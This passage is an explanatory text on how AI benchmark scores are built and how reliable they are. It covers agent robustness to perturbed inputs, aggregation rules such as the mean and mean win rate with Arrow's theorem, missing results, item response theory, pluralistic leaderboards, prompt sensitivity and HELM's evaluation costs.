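Many current models work as agents, which take a series of actions with software tools instead of answering one question. Agents can run into problems other than a typo in the request. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) made 12 kinds of change to the information that agents receive. It removed something, added something irrelevant or inserted an error in each of four sources: the user's request, documents that describe procedures, notes carried over from earlier work, and descriptions of the tools.

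The team ran ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon has long tasks that use several software applications. Each model attempted every task once without changes and once with each kind of change, so it had 25 clean runs and 300 perturbed runs per benchmark. These are the scores for seven of the models, out of 100:

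| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |

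On APEX-Agents, a model's accuracy on clean tasks is a poor guide to its score when information is faulty. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score of the ten models but only the seventh-best perturbed score. The top four models were within 7 points of each other on clean tasks but almost 34 points apart on perturbed ones. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same clean score, but on perturbed tasks one lost 10 points and the other almost 28. Across all ten models, the correlation between clean and perturbed scores works out to 0.71.

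On Toolathlon it is 0.97, so the same check would make the perturbed column look redundant, but the models lost very different shares of their clean scores, from 11.6% for Claude Opus 5 to 55.6% for GLM-5.2. Xu and colleagues also found that the models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated, so a robustness score from one kind of work may not apply to another.

They then compared each model's percentage loss with its score on a general capability index. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant with only ten models. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others. The two DeepSeek models were one point apart on the index, but on APEX-Agents one lost 4.4% of its score and the other 46.6%.

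The study's clean score comes from a single attempt at each of 25 tasks, so a model that was lucky on those attempts will look more fragile than it is. Luck may explain some of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41-point drop, but probably not all of it. The Toolathlon tasks were those that finished within the team's computing budget, and they may not be typical of the other 54. All the models ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent software, which may suit some better than others.

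These perturbations also test more than HELM's did. Some removed information that the agent needed, so it had to ask the user. Failing to ask is a different weakness from being confused by a misspelling, and on Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request hurt performance most. The results are good evidence that accuracy on unperturbed tasks can be a bad guide to an agent's reliability, but they don't show that HELM's typo column would be equally informative today.

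Success rates also leave out how many extra tokens an agent uses to cope with faulty information. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on perturbed tasks, it used an average of 73% more tokens than when it succeeded on clean ones. The median barely changed, so a small number of very long runs caused the increase. A company that pays by the token would want to know about these runs even if the agent finished the task.

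### Calibration and gaps between groups

HELM Lite dropped calibration because it lacked the data, not because accuracy made calibration redundant. Models' stated confidence can now supply that data. But calibration error can fall just because accuracy rises, so a calibration column meant to show something accuracy does not should also include AUROC, which measures whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

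AgentPerturb provides some evidence on this for agents. Xu and colleagues read the records of 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the clean task but failed the perturbed one. In 27, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In 13, its first visible mistake was to accept a faulty value and carry it through to the result. These cases are all failures by one model, so they can't show how often agents notice faulty information and recover. But an agent that fails without any sign of doubt gives nobody a reason to check its work, so a user might want more than a success rate.

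There is less evidence about gaps between groups. Xu and colleagues and Kostić and colleagues measured robustness, so their results can't show whether such gaps still follow accuracy in current models. HELM's 2022 correlation for fairness doesn't settle the question either, because a worst-case score is linked to accuracy by construction. A direct test would measure the accuracy of many current models on real text from two groups and check whether the difference shrinks as overall accuracy rises. Until someone runs this test on the kind of text a service handles, its operator would be better off measuring the gap than assuming that a more accurate model has a smaller one.

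## How is a matrix of scores turned into a ranking?

Two models can be ordered from a matrix alone only if one is at least as good as the other in every cell. This is rare, so a leaderboard needs an aggregation rule, which combines many cells into one score or ranking. Stanford's team used the mean win rate for HELM Classic and HELM Lite, then switched to the plain mean for HELM Capabilities in March 2025. The two rules can rank the same models differently.

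### The mean and the mean win rate

The mean is a model's average score over all scenarios:

$$\text{mean}(A)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}x_{A,s}$$

Here $x_{A,s}$ is model A's score on scenario $s$, and $S$ is the number of scenarios. The mean win rate ignores the size of the scores. For each scenario it takes the share of the other models that A beats, then averages those shares:

$$\text{mean win rate}(A)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{w_{A,s}}{M-1}$$

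$M$ is the number of models, and $w_{A,s}$ is how many of them A beats on scenario $s$.

HELM Lite scores some scenarios by exact match, others by F1, and translation by BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. Stanford CRFM acknowledged that a mean is easy to understand and meaningful on its own, but called averaging such different metrics "dubious semantically". A win rate works with any units because it depends only on which of two scores is higher. However, the team also noted that a win rate can't be interpreted without knowing which other models were compared.

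That drawback is bigger than it sounds. Here are four invented models on three scenarios:

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four | Mean | Mean with scenario 3 divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.667 | 0.517 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.687 | 0.507 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.56 | – | 0.44 | 0.487 | 0.319 |
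| D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.52 | – | 0.11 | 0.407 | 0.251 |

With only A and B on the leaderboard, A leads by winning two of the three scenarios. Adding C ties A and B at a mean win rate of 0.67, and adding D puts B ahead, 0.78 to 0.67, even though A's and B's scores haven't changed. C and D are much weaker than both on the first two scenarios, so A stays one place above B there. On the third, they rank between B and A, so A drops from one place below B to three.

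The mean puts B first throughout, because the order of A and B depends only on their own scores. But if the tester divides every score on the third scenario by ten, A leads, because B's 10-point advantage on that scenario shrinks to one point, which is less than A's two small leads combined. The division adds no information about the models, and it would not change the win rates.

Stanford CRFM said it dropped the mean win rate in HELM Capabilities because that metric depends on the set of models, as above, and because small changes in a score can reverse ranks. Suppose B had scored 0.81 on the first scenario instead of 0.78. Its mean score would rise by only 0.01, but its lead over A in win rate would triple, from 0.11 to 0.33.

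The team put all five scores on the same range before averaging them. Four already ran from 0 to 1. Judges on WildBench, the conversation test, give marks from 1 to 10, so the team rescaled these to make 1 equal 0 and 10 equal 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, mainly because of a high score on the mathematics test, Omni-MATH. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed with 0.674. Because the mean covers five scenarios, Gemini would have lost its lead if its Omni-MATH score had been about 0.025 lower.

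### The same scores under both rules

Sharing a range does not give scenarios equal influence, because scores can still bunch together within it. HELM Long Context, a leaderboard from September 2025 for models that read very long inputs, is a good example. It averages five tests with four kinds of metric. These are its top five models out of 11. The last column is not on the leaderboard but follows from the published scores of all 11 models, with ties counted as losses:

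| Model | Questions on one passage | Questions linking passages | Multiple choice on a novel | Summary of a novel | Retrieving one of several similar texts | Mean | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 | 0.68 |
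| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 | 0.70 |

Across all 11 models, the summary scores run from 0.110 to 0.176, because summaries in a model's own words rarely score high on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference text. Scores on questions that link passages run from 0.35 to 0.70. The designers gave both tests a weight of one fifth, so going from worst to best adds 0.013 to a model's mean on summaries and 0.07 on the linked questions. The summaries therefore have less than a fifth of the influence of the linked questions.

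GPT-4.1 ranks first by both mean score and win rate. Llama 4 Maverick moves from fifth by mean to second by win rate, while GPT-4.1 mini drops from second to joint fourth. The win-rate order isn't necessarily the true one, because the win rate counts even a negligible gap as a full place. On the retrieval test, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Maverick and GPT-4.1 scored 0.216, 0.215 and 0.214 on 100 items, which is effectively a tie.

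### Borda's count and Arrow's theorem

The mean win rate is a rescaled Borda count, a voting method named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter (here, a scenario) ranks the candidates (the models), and a candidate gets one point for each one ranked below it. In the invented matrix, A gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points, B gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, C gets 4 and D gets 1. Dividing these by nine, the highest possible score, gives the mean win rates.

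The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule of this kind has some such fault. Suppose there are at least three models and at least two voters, which can be scenarios or metrics, and that the rule uses only the order in which each voter places the models. Then no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of orders.
- **Social ordering:** the result is a consistent ranking of all the models, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
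- **Weak Pareto:** if every voter puts A above B, so does the result.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single voter's strict preferences always decide the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of A and B in the result depends only on how each voter orders A and B, not on where other models stand.

The mean win rate meets the first four conditions and fails independence, which is why C and D could reverse A and B. A simple majority vote on each pair of models passes independence but can fail to produce a ranking at all. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a case in HELM's results for formal logic, one of the 57 subjects in MMLU. They let three metrics vote:

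| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two votes to one. These results form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three.

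Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. When they instead ranked models by their average place, which is equivalent to a Borda count, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, for instance, Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models, but adding Llama-2 reversed their order. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models, so it ranked below both on accuracy. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude dropped a place on time.

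These counts are less alarming than they look, because the 22 fully tested models form 1,540 possible trios per subject, and one circle among them is enough for a subject to count. Length is also an odd metric to count as a vote. It seems to measure the model's reply, and if so, a one-byte difference on a multiple-choice question might be only a space before the letter, yet it cancels out Qwen1.5's 9-point lead in accuracy over GPT-3.5. All rules that use only the order of the models on each metric, including the mean win rate, have this weakness.

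Arrow's theorem does not apply to the mean because the mean uses the size of each score, but this also makes the mean depend on the units of each metric. Treating 10 points on one scenario as worth five times as much as 2 points on another assumes that a point means the same thing on both, which is doubtful if one is scored by exact match and the other by ROUGE-L.

### When do the votes agree?

Gordienko and colleagues object to the condition of universal domain because real metrics don't produce every possible combination of orders, and some patterns rule out circles. In one such pattern, single-peakedness, the models can be placed in a line, such as from small to large, so that each metric ranks one point on the line highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. If the number of metrics is also odd, majority voting gives a consistent ranking that meets Arrow's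 other conditions.

Across 83 sets of models from HELM's MMLU results, most with three to five models, the majority vote was consistent in 80.84% of cases when the voters were one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. It was consistent in 99.94% of cases with two measures of accuracy and one of efficiency, but that result is nearly guaranteed because HELM's accuracy measures here differ only in how much extra text they allow around the answer, so two of them usually agree and outvote the third metric. The 80.84% figure is therefore the better test of whether different qualities can be combined into one ranking. It would probably be lower for a full leaderboard, since larger sets of models showed less of the structure that helps keep the vote consistent.

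If the vote produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, benchmark organizers can publish a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, the vote produced a full ranking for 40, a clear winner for another 21, and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19.

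*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as voters. It distinguishes ordinal benchmarks, which combine rankings, from cardinal ones, which combine numerical scores. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. Sensitivity is how much the overall result moves after a change that should be irrelevant. *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from Hardt's research group, Social Foundations of Computation, can measure both. Its description gives adding weak models as an example of an irrelevant change. The group reports that greater diversity went with greater sensitivity in tests on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks.

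The invented matrix helps to explain why. If A had beaten B on all three scenarios, no newcomer could have put B ahead on win rate, and no rescaling could have put B ahead on the mean. The order could change only because the third scenario ranked A and B differently from the other two. Designers look for scenarios that rank models differently, because a row that repeats another adds nothing. A good matrix therefore tends to have a less stable ranking than a narrow benchmark. This instability also lets developers game a ranking by win rate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) studies the wider problem of manipulation.

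### What to do with empty cells

Both rules assume a full table, and few tables are full. Suppose nobody has tested A on the third scenario, where its true score would be 0.50. The tester has several options, and they don't agree on the leader:

| Treatment of the empty cell | A's mean | B's mean | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores A has | 0.750 | 0.687 | A |
| Count the gap as zero | 0.500 | 0.687 | B |
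| Drop scenario 3 for every model | 0.750 | 0.730 | A |
| Drop A from the ranking | – | 0.687 | B |
| Predict A's score from its other results (0.62) | 0.707 | 0.687 | A |
| True score (0.50) | 0.667 | 0.687 | B |

Averaging only the available scores raises a model's average when its worst test is skipped. Developers who choose which results to publish could exploit this, so the method is a poor choice when they supply their own scores. Counting missing scores as zeros removes the incentive to skip tests but penalizes a model for a gap that may be the tester's fault. Dropping the scenario treats all models alike, but it removes the only row on which B was clearly better. Gordienko and colleagues instead dropped a model, Google's Gemini Pro, because HELM had results for it on only 5 of the 57 subjects.

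The prediction of 0.62, based on A's lead of 0.02 over B on both other scenarios, is sensible but wrong by 12 points. Predictions can be more accurate with more data. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a table of 16 AI agent systems and 5,896 tasks. The team hid half of the results and predicted them from similar tasks in the same benchmark and from a simplified version of the table. These predictions were better than using each task's average in 41 of 53 benchmarks, with a median improvement of 24.3%. The gains were largest in benchmarks with very similar tasks, where a missing result also matters least.

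### Estimating one hidden ability

Instead of filling each gap separately, a tester can estimate one hidden number for each model and use it to explain all the scores. Item response theory, which comes from the design of school and aptitude tests, does this by estimating the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

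Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Suppose one model gets 73% of a set of questions with difficulty −1, and another gets 50% of a set with difficulty 1. The formula gives the first model an ability of 0 and the second an ability of 1. The second model is stronger despite its lower raw score because its questions were harder. To put the difficulties on a common scale, the tester needs some overlap, such as a few other models that answered both sets.

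In June 2025, Stanford CRFM fitted the Rasch model to results from five HELM leaderboards, covering 183 language models and more than 78,000 questions. The fitted model distinguished right answers from wrong ones in results it had not seen, with an average AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. On CivilComments, where all the language models faced the same questions, its ability estimates put them in the same order as their average scores. The method therefore adds nothing to the ranking when the table of right and wrong answers is complete, but it is useful when language models have answered different questions.

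ONEBench, which Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues presented in 2024, applies a similar approach to orderings. It pools individual items from many benchmarks, records which models did better on each, and estimates a single strength per model from those comparisons, so it can combine items with different metrics. The team reported that the rankings barely changed when about 95% of the measurements were missing. That is encouraging for gaps that arise by chance, but it may not hold when developers leave out their bad results.

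*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (December 2025), works with whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Its formula resembles the Rasch model:

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The method can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they share no benchmark, provided that other models connect them through shared benchmarks. This matters because benchmarks become too easy within a few years to separate the best models.

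The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used to compare how long each leading model stayed ahead. GPT-4 led the longest, for about a year after its release in March 2023, followed by OpenAI's o1 at a little over three months. Epoch AI publishes a lower and an upper bound with each model's score. The bounds are useful because a model with few results has an uncertain position.

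### What one number hides

In both formulas, the more capable model has the higher expected score on every test. A and B in the invented matrix break this assumption, since A is slightly better on two scenarios and B is clearly better on the third. A latent-ability model has to treat one of those results as noise. If B really is better at the third kind of task, the ability score won't show this to someone who needs that task done.

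*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* gives an idea of how much information is lost when scores are reduced to a single dimension. The team used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between systems. The best combination explained 67.1% of the variation across benchmarks but only 32.0% across individual tasks. Part of the difference is probably luck, which affects a single task's result more than an average over many tasks. The figures also rest on only 16 systems. Even so, about a third of the variation remains unexplained across benchmarks, where luck should matter much less.

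Benchmark names are not very good guides to the other dimensions either. For 17 of 54 benchmarks, tasks from other benchmarks predicted the hidden results better than tasks from the same one. Benchmarks also vary in how much their own tasks agree. On WideSearch, a few well-chosen tasks gave almost the same ranking as the full set (a rank correlation of 0.99). On the cybersecurity test CyberGym, the correlation was 0.75, so its single score covers a wider mix of skills.

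*Position* (2026) argues that claims that a model is the state of the art become less informative as a benchmark's tasks become more varied. A low win rate, for example, can come from weak performance or from tasks that conflict. Three models have a mean win rate of 0.48 on HELM Long Context, but they are not interchangeable for a company that wants summaries of long documents. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was in the middle on every task. Llama 4 Scout wrote the best summaries of the 11 models but was eighth on both sets of passage questions. Amazon Nova Premier was second on the multiple-choice questions and ninth on summaries.

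### Should there be a single ranking at all?

Any mean requires a choice of weights, even if they are equal. Weighting HELM Classic's scenarios equally would favour question answering, which has the most scenarios. In the invented matrix, B leads on the mean as long as the third scenario has more than one sixth of the total weight. The right weight depends on what the user needs, so further testing of A and B cannot determine it. That is why Dynaboard, the earlier leaderboard from Ma and colleagues, let users set their own weights. The Pareto frontier needs no weights, but it usually leaves several models to choose from.

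*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, ICML 2026) deals with users who want different things. It targets Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, which is like the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a question. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance that one language model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths, not on who is voting.

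A hypothetical example has six models, a to f, and two populations of users. In the divided population, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the mixed population, tastes vary more, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. For every pair of models, the share of users who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, so Arena's method ranks the models from a to f in both. Every user in the mixed population who tries the top three models will find their favourite, but 40% of users in the divided population will find only the three they like least.

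Haghtalab and colleagues propose local stability as a remedy. A list of the top $k$ models is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most $1/k$ of users prefer that model to all those on the list. In the divided population, the list of a, b and c fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f makes the list stable. The team wants the list at every cut-off in a ranking to pass this test, at least approximately, and designed a method that needs only a modest number of comparisons from each user.

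For $k=1$, the condition allows up to 100% of users to prefer another model, so it does not restrict which model ranks first, the position that gets the most attention. For a list of $k$ models, the proven guarantee limits the share of unhappy users to roughly $16/k$, so it guarantees nothing for lists of 16 or fewer. In experiments with data derived from Arena, the method did much better than this guarantee, and Arena's current ranking sometimes failed the test. But those experiments were partly synthetic, so they are better evidence that the problem can occur than of how often it affects real users.

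There is still a good case for a single score. People usually have to pick one model, and if a leaderboard offers no ranking, they will combine the columns by eye or look only at accuracy. A record of progress over several years also needs a single scale. Models that do well on one capability also tend to do well on others. Besides the 67.1% above, Stanford CRFM found a rank correlation of 0.90 between models' positions on HELM Long Context and on HELM Capabilities, even though their tasks are quite different.

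All of this evidence comes from capability tests, so it supports a single capability score much more than a single score for the whole matrix. No comparable evidence justifies adding accuracy to bias, or averaging how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. To rank models across such different qualities, a leaderboard's designer has to decide how much of one quality is worth giving up for another. The designer can at least publish the weights and how far they can move before the leader changes. For A and B, calculating this takes one line of arithmetic.

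## How reliable are the scores, and what do they cost?

HELM gave all models the same prompts, but even shared conditions can favour one model over another. For multiple-choice questions, the tester can put all the options in one prompt and ask for a letter, or show the model one option at a time and take the one it gives the highest probability. A third format adjusts these probabilities for how likely each option is without the question, so that common phrases have no advantage.

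Liang and colleagues compared the three formats on six models. These are the accuracies of Meta's OPT-175B and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model:

| Format | OPT-175B on HellaSwag | OPT-175B on OpenBookQA | Anthropic's model on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options in one prompt | 30.2% | 30.9% | 69.6% |
| One option at a time | 79.1% | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| One option at a time, adjusted | 54.8% | 58.6% | 55.8% |

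OPT-175B was one of the most accurate models on HellaSwag when given one answer option at a time, but not much better than guessing when given all the options together. All six models did best with one option at a time on this test, which makes sense because HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and language models are trained to predict continuations.

OpenBookQA is a harder case because no format suited every model. Putting all the options in one prompt was the best format for Anthropic's model and the worst for the other five. Anthropic's model is level with OPT-175B when the tester shows one option at a time, leads by almost 39 points when all the options are in one prompt, and leads by 11 when each model gets its best format. All three comparisons are standardised or even-handed in some sense, but they give very different results.

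The worked examples in the prompt also affect scores. Liang and colleagues ran each test with three random sets of examples. For 24 of 28 models, the typical difference between the best and worst set was under 3 points. But on NaturalQuestions with the relevant passage included, OpenAI's davinci had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636. On the same test, one change to the wording around the question gave Anthropic's model an accuracy of 67.3% but cut BLOOM's from about 60% to 8.5%.

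### Are newer models less sensitive to the prompt?

Larger models have not outgrown this problem. *Brittlebench* includes results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice tests. For each type of change, the team took the version that hurt a model most and measured how far accuracy fell from the original:

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
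| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 points | 9.3 points | 9.4 points |
| Extra characters before or after the text | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added text, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Taking the worst version exaggerates the typical loss. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. Still, two of the strongest models of late 2025 lost several points because of changes that would not trouble a human reader.

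The *Brittlebench* team also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. If $p_i$ is the share of wordings of question $i$ that the model gets right, $n$ is the number of questions and $\bar p$ is the overall accuracy, then for one test:

$$\text{brittleness}=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

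Suppose a model always gets five of ten questions right, always gets three wrong, and gets the other two right in half of their wordings. Its accuracy is 60%, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The two unstable questions contribute 0.25 each, which is 0.05 when averaged over all ten. Brittleness is 0.05/0.24, or 21%. It reached about 50% for some real models. That figure is an upper limit, because the team ran each wording only once and could not separate its effect from random variation in the model's answers.

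A single change of wording changed the models' ranking in 63% of cases, but that figure includes cases where only two models with close scores swapped places. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites earlier findings that paraphrases can change individual answers without changing overall accuracy or the rough ranking.

### Tables in 35 formats

The same question arises for tables, which people store in many formats. In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on ten datasets of questions and writing tasks about tables. They wrote each table in seven formats, such as JSON and HTML, and in five arrangements, the original and four others, such as one with the rows shuffled. This gave 35 versions of each item, all with the same correct answer.

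Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models in the study, averaged 0.50. On a typical item, its score differed by 0.30 between its best and worst formats. This range would probably be smaller with fewer than 35 versions, but a test in one format is still weak evidence of whether a model can handle a particular table.

No format was best overall, so a benchmark can't solve the problem by choosing the right one. Switching among the seven formats changed any one model's overall score by at most 0.06, but even changes this small could easily reorder the top models, because three tied for first place at 0.50 and several others were close behind.

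The team measured how much the rankings changed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and 0 when they have nothing in common. For FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, W was 0.35 for rankings based on a single version and 0.93 for rankings based on 11 versions. For NumericNLG, which asks for descriptions of scientific tables, W rose only from 0.29 to 0.54.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also found that 50 items in two versions each gave about as reliable a ranking as 100 items in one version. Both designs take the same computation (100 queries), but using two versions saves the work of writing and labelling 50 more items, which can be the harder part in a specialised field.

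### The same prompt for everyone, or each model's best?

Liang and colleagues wanted models to respond well to plain requests, without "model-specific incantations". That is a good reason to give every model the same simple prompt, which is close to how an ordinary person uses a chatbot. A company that builds a product on a model will spend time finding a prompt that works, so it may care more about what the model can do with a good prompt.

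Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much this choice matters. They took six models and seven tests and compared HELM's standard prompt with four alternatives from DSPy, a software package for building prompts. One alternative kept HELM's instruction but changed the layout, and another also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other two searched automatically for good worked examples, and one of them for good instructions as well. Giving each model its best prompt raised scores by about 6 points on average and changed the ranking on five of the seven tests. These are the results for the two leading models:

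| Test | o3-mini, standard prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard prompt | o3-mini, best prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 34.0% | 21.0% | 34.7% | 35.3% |
| Average of seven tests | 70.9% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 69.8% |

The new ranking on each test is uncertain because the scores have margins of error of about 3 points. But Claude's 13-point deficit on MedCalc-Bench disappeared, and that change is far too large to be noise.

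Most of the improvement came from asking the models to reason step by step. The average over all six models was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the new layout, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning, and 66.3% with the automatic searches. OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering even if the prompt doesn't ask it to, and it gained little. Giving every model HELM's prompt had in effect let o3-mini reason while the others answered at once, so the conditions were not equal.

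Testers can also equalise conditions by turning reasoning off. Stanford CRFM did this in HELM Arabic and excluded models whose reasoning can't be switched off. The leaderboard therefore compares models on equal terms, but it has no scores for people who want to use one of the excluded models.

If each model is scored with its best prompt, the result depends on how hard someone searched for that prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and reports that a single developer could shift the rankings by several places by optimising its own prompt. Letting developers supply their prompts would therefore favour those with the most time and money. Aali and colleagues partly avoided this by running the same search for every model and keeping the test questions out of it. However, they chose the best of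 the five prompts by their test scores, which makes the "best prompt" figures slightly too high.

A fair compromise would be to give all models the same handful of prompts, including one that allows reasoning, and publish the average score and the range. Scores from tuned prompts could go in a separate column, with the same search budget for each model. The main obstacle is cost, since five prompts require five times as many queries as one.

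### What HELM Classic cost to run

Cost was already a constraint in 2022. HELM Classic's 17.4 million queries used 12.2 billion tokens, about 700 per query. They cost $38,001 in fees and took about 19,500 GPU hours. Liang and colleagues left commercial models out of their extra prompt experiments because of the expense.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, note that testing a single model on a benchmark of this size can cost more than $10,000 or take more than 4,000 GPU hours. They used HELM's published results to find out which uses of that money and computing time made the ranking more reliable. They call a result reliable if it would stay much the same had the benchmark's designers made other, equally sensible choices.

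### How does Decision Impact on Reliability work?

Their measure, Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR), shows how much a result depends on one design choice. HELM's choice of 16 core scenarios is a good example. Perlitz and colleagues drew 16 scenarios at random from the original 16, with repeats allowed, so some appeared twice or more and others not at all. An average draw of this kind contains about ten different scenarios. They ranked the 37 models on the new set, compared the result with the original ranking, and repeated this 1,000 times. In symbols:

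$$\text{DIoR}=\text{lower end of the 95\% interval for } f\big(s_{c_0}(M),\,s_c(M)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of models, $c_0$ is the original choice of scenarios, $c$ is a random alternative, $s$ is the rule that scores or ranks the models, and $f$ measures how similar two results are, from 0 to 1. DIoR is the lower end of the interval for the similarity, so if the interval runs from 0.80 to 0.95, DIoR is 0.80. This is a cautious choice because the lower end is the poorest agreement that is plausible.

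The right measure of similarity depends on what the reader wants to know. The team used Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of models keep their order, to compare full rankings. They used the probability that the top two models swap places to check the choice of best model, and repeated that test five times, removing the leader each time, to avoid depending on one particular pair. They compared mean win rates to assess the quality of each model.

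### Fewer items or fewer scenarios?

The choice of scenarios was unreliable for all three purposes. A different but equally reasonable set could well have given HELM another ranking and another winner. Removing scenarios made the results much less reliable, but removing items from each scenario had little effect. A tenth of the items gave almost the same ranking as the full set, and one four-hundredth was enough to sort the models into the same small groups.

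This is because HELM had about 65,000 items but only 16 scenarios. Extra items make the score on each scenario more precise, but they can't show how a model would do on a new scenario. Using fewer items per scenario is therefore a better way to cut costs than dropping scenarios. HELM Lite has ten scenarios and HELM Capabilities only five, so their rankings probably depend even more on which scenarios the designers picked.

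One reasonable objection is that redrawing the scenarios treats them as a random sample from a larger pool, when HELM's designers chose them deliberately. If the 16 had covered every important use of a language model, there would be no equally good alternatives, and redrawing them would exaggerate the uncertainty. Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. It seems fair for HELM Classic, whose designers could have picked other datasets for most of their tasks.

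When Perlitz and colleagues redrew HELM's items, neighbouring models often swapped places, even with every item included. Models two places apart were easier to separate, and a quarter of the computation kept the error rate below 5%. The researchers concluded that with HELM as it stood, "discussing the top model is pointless", though the broad ranking was sound.

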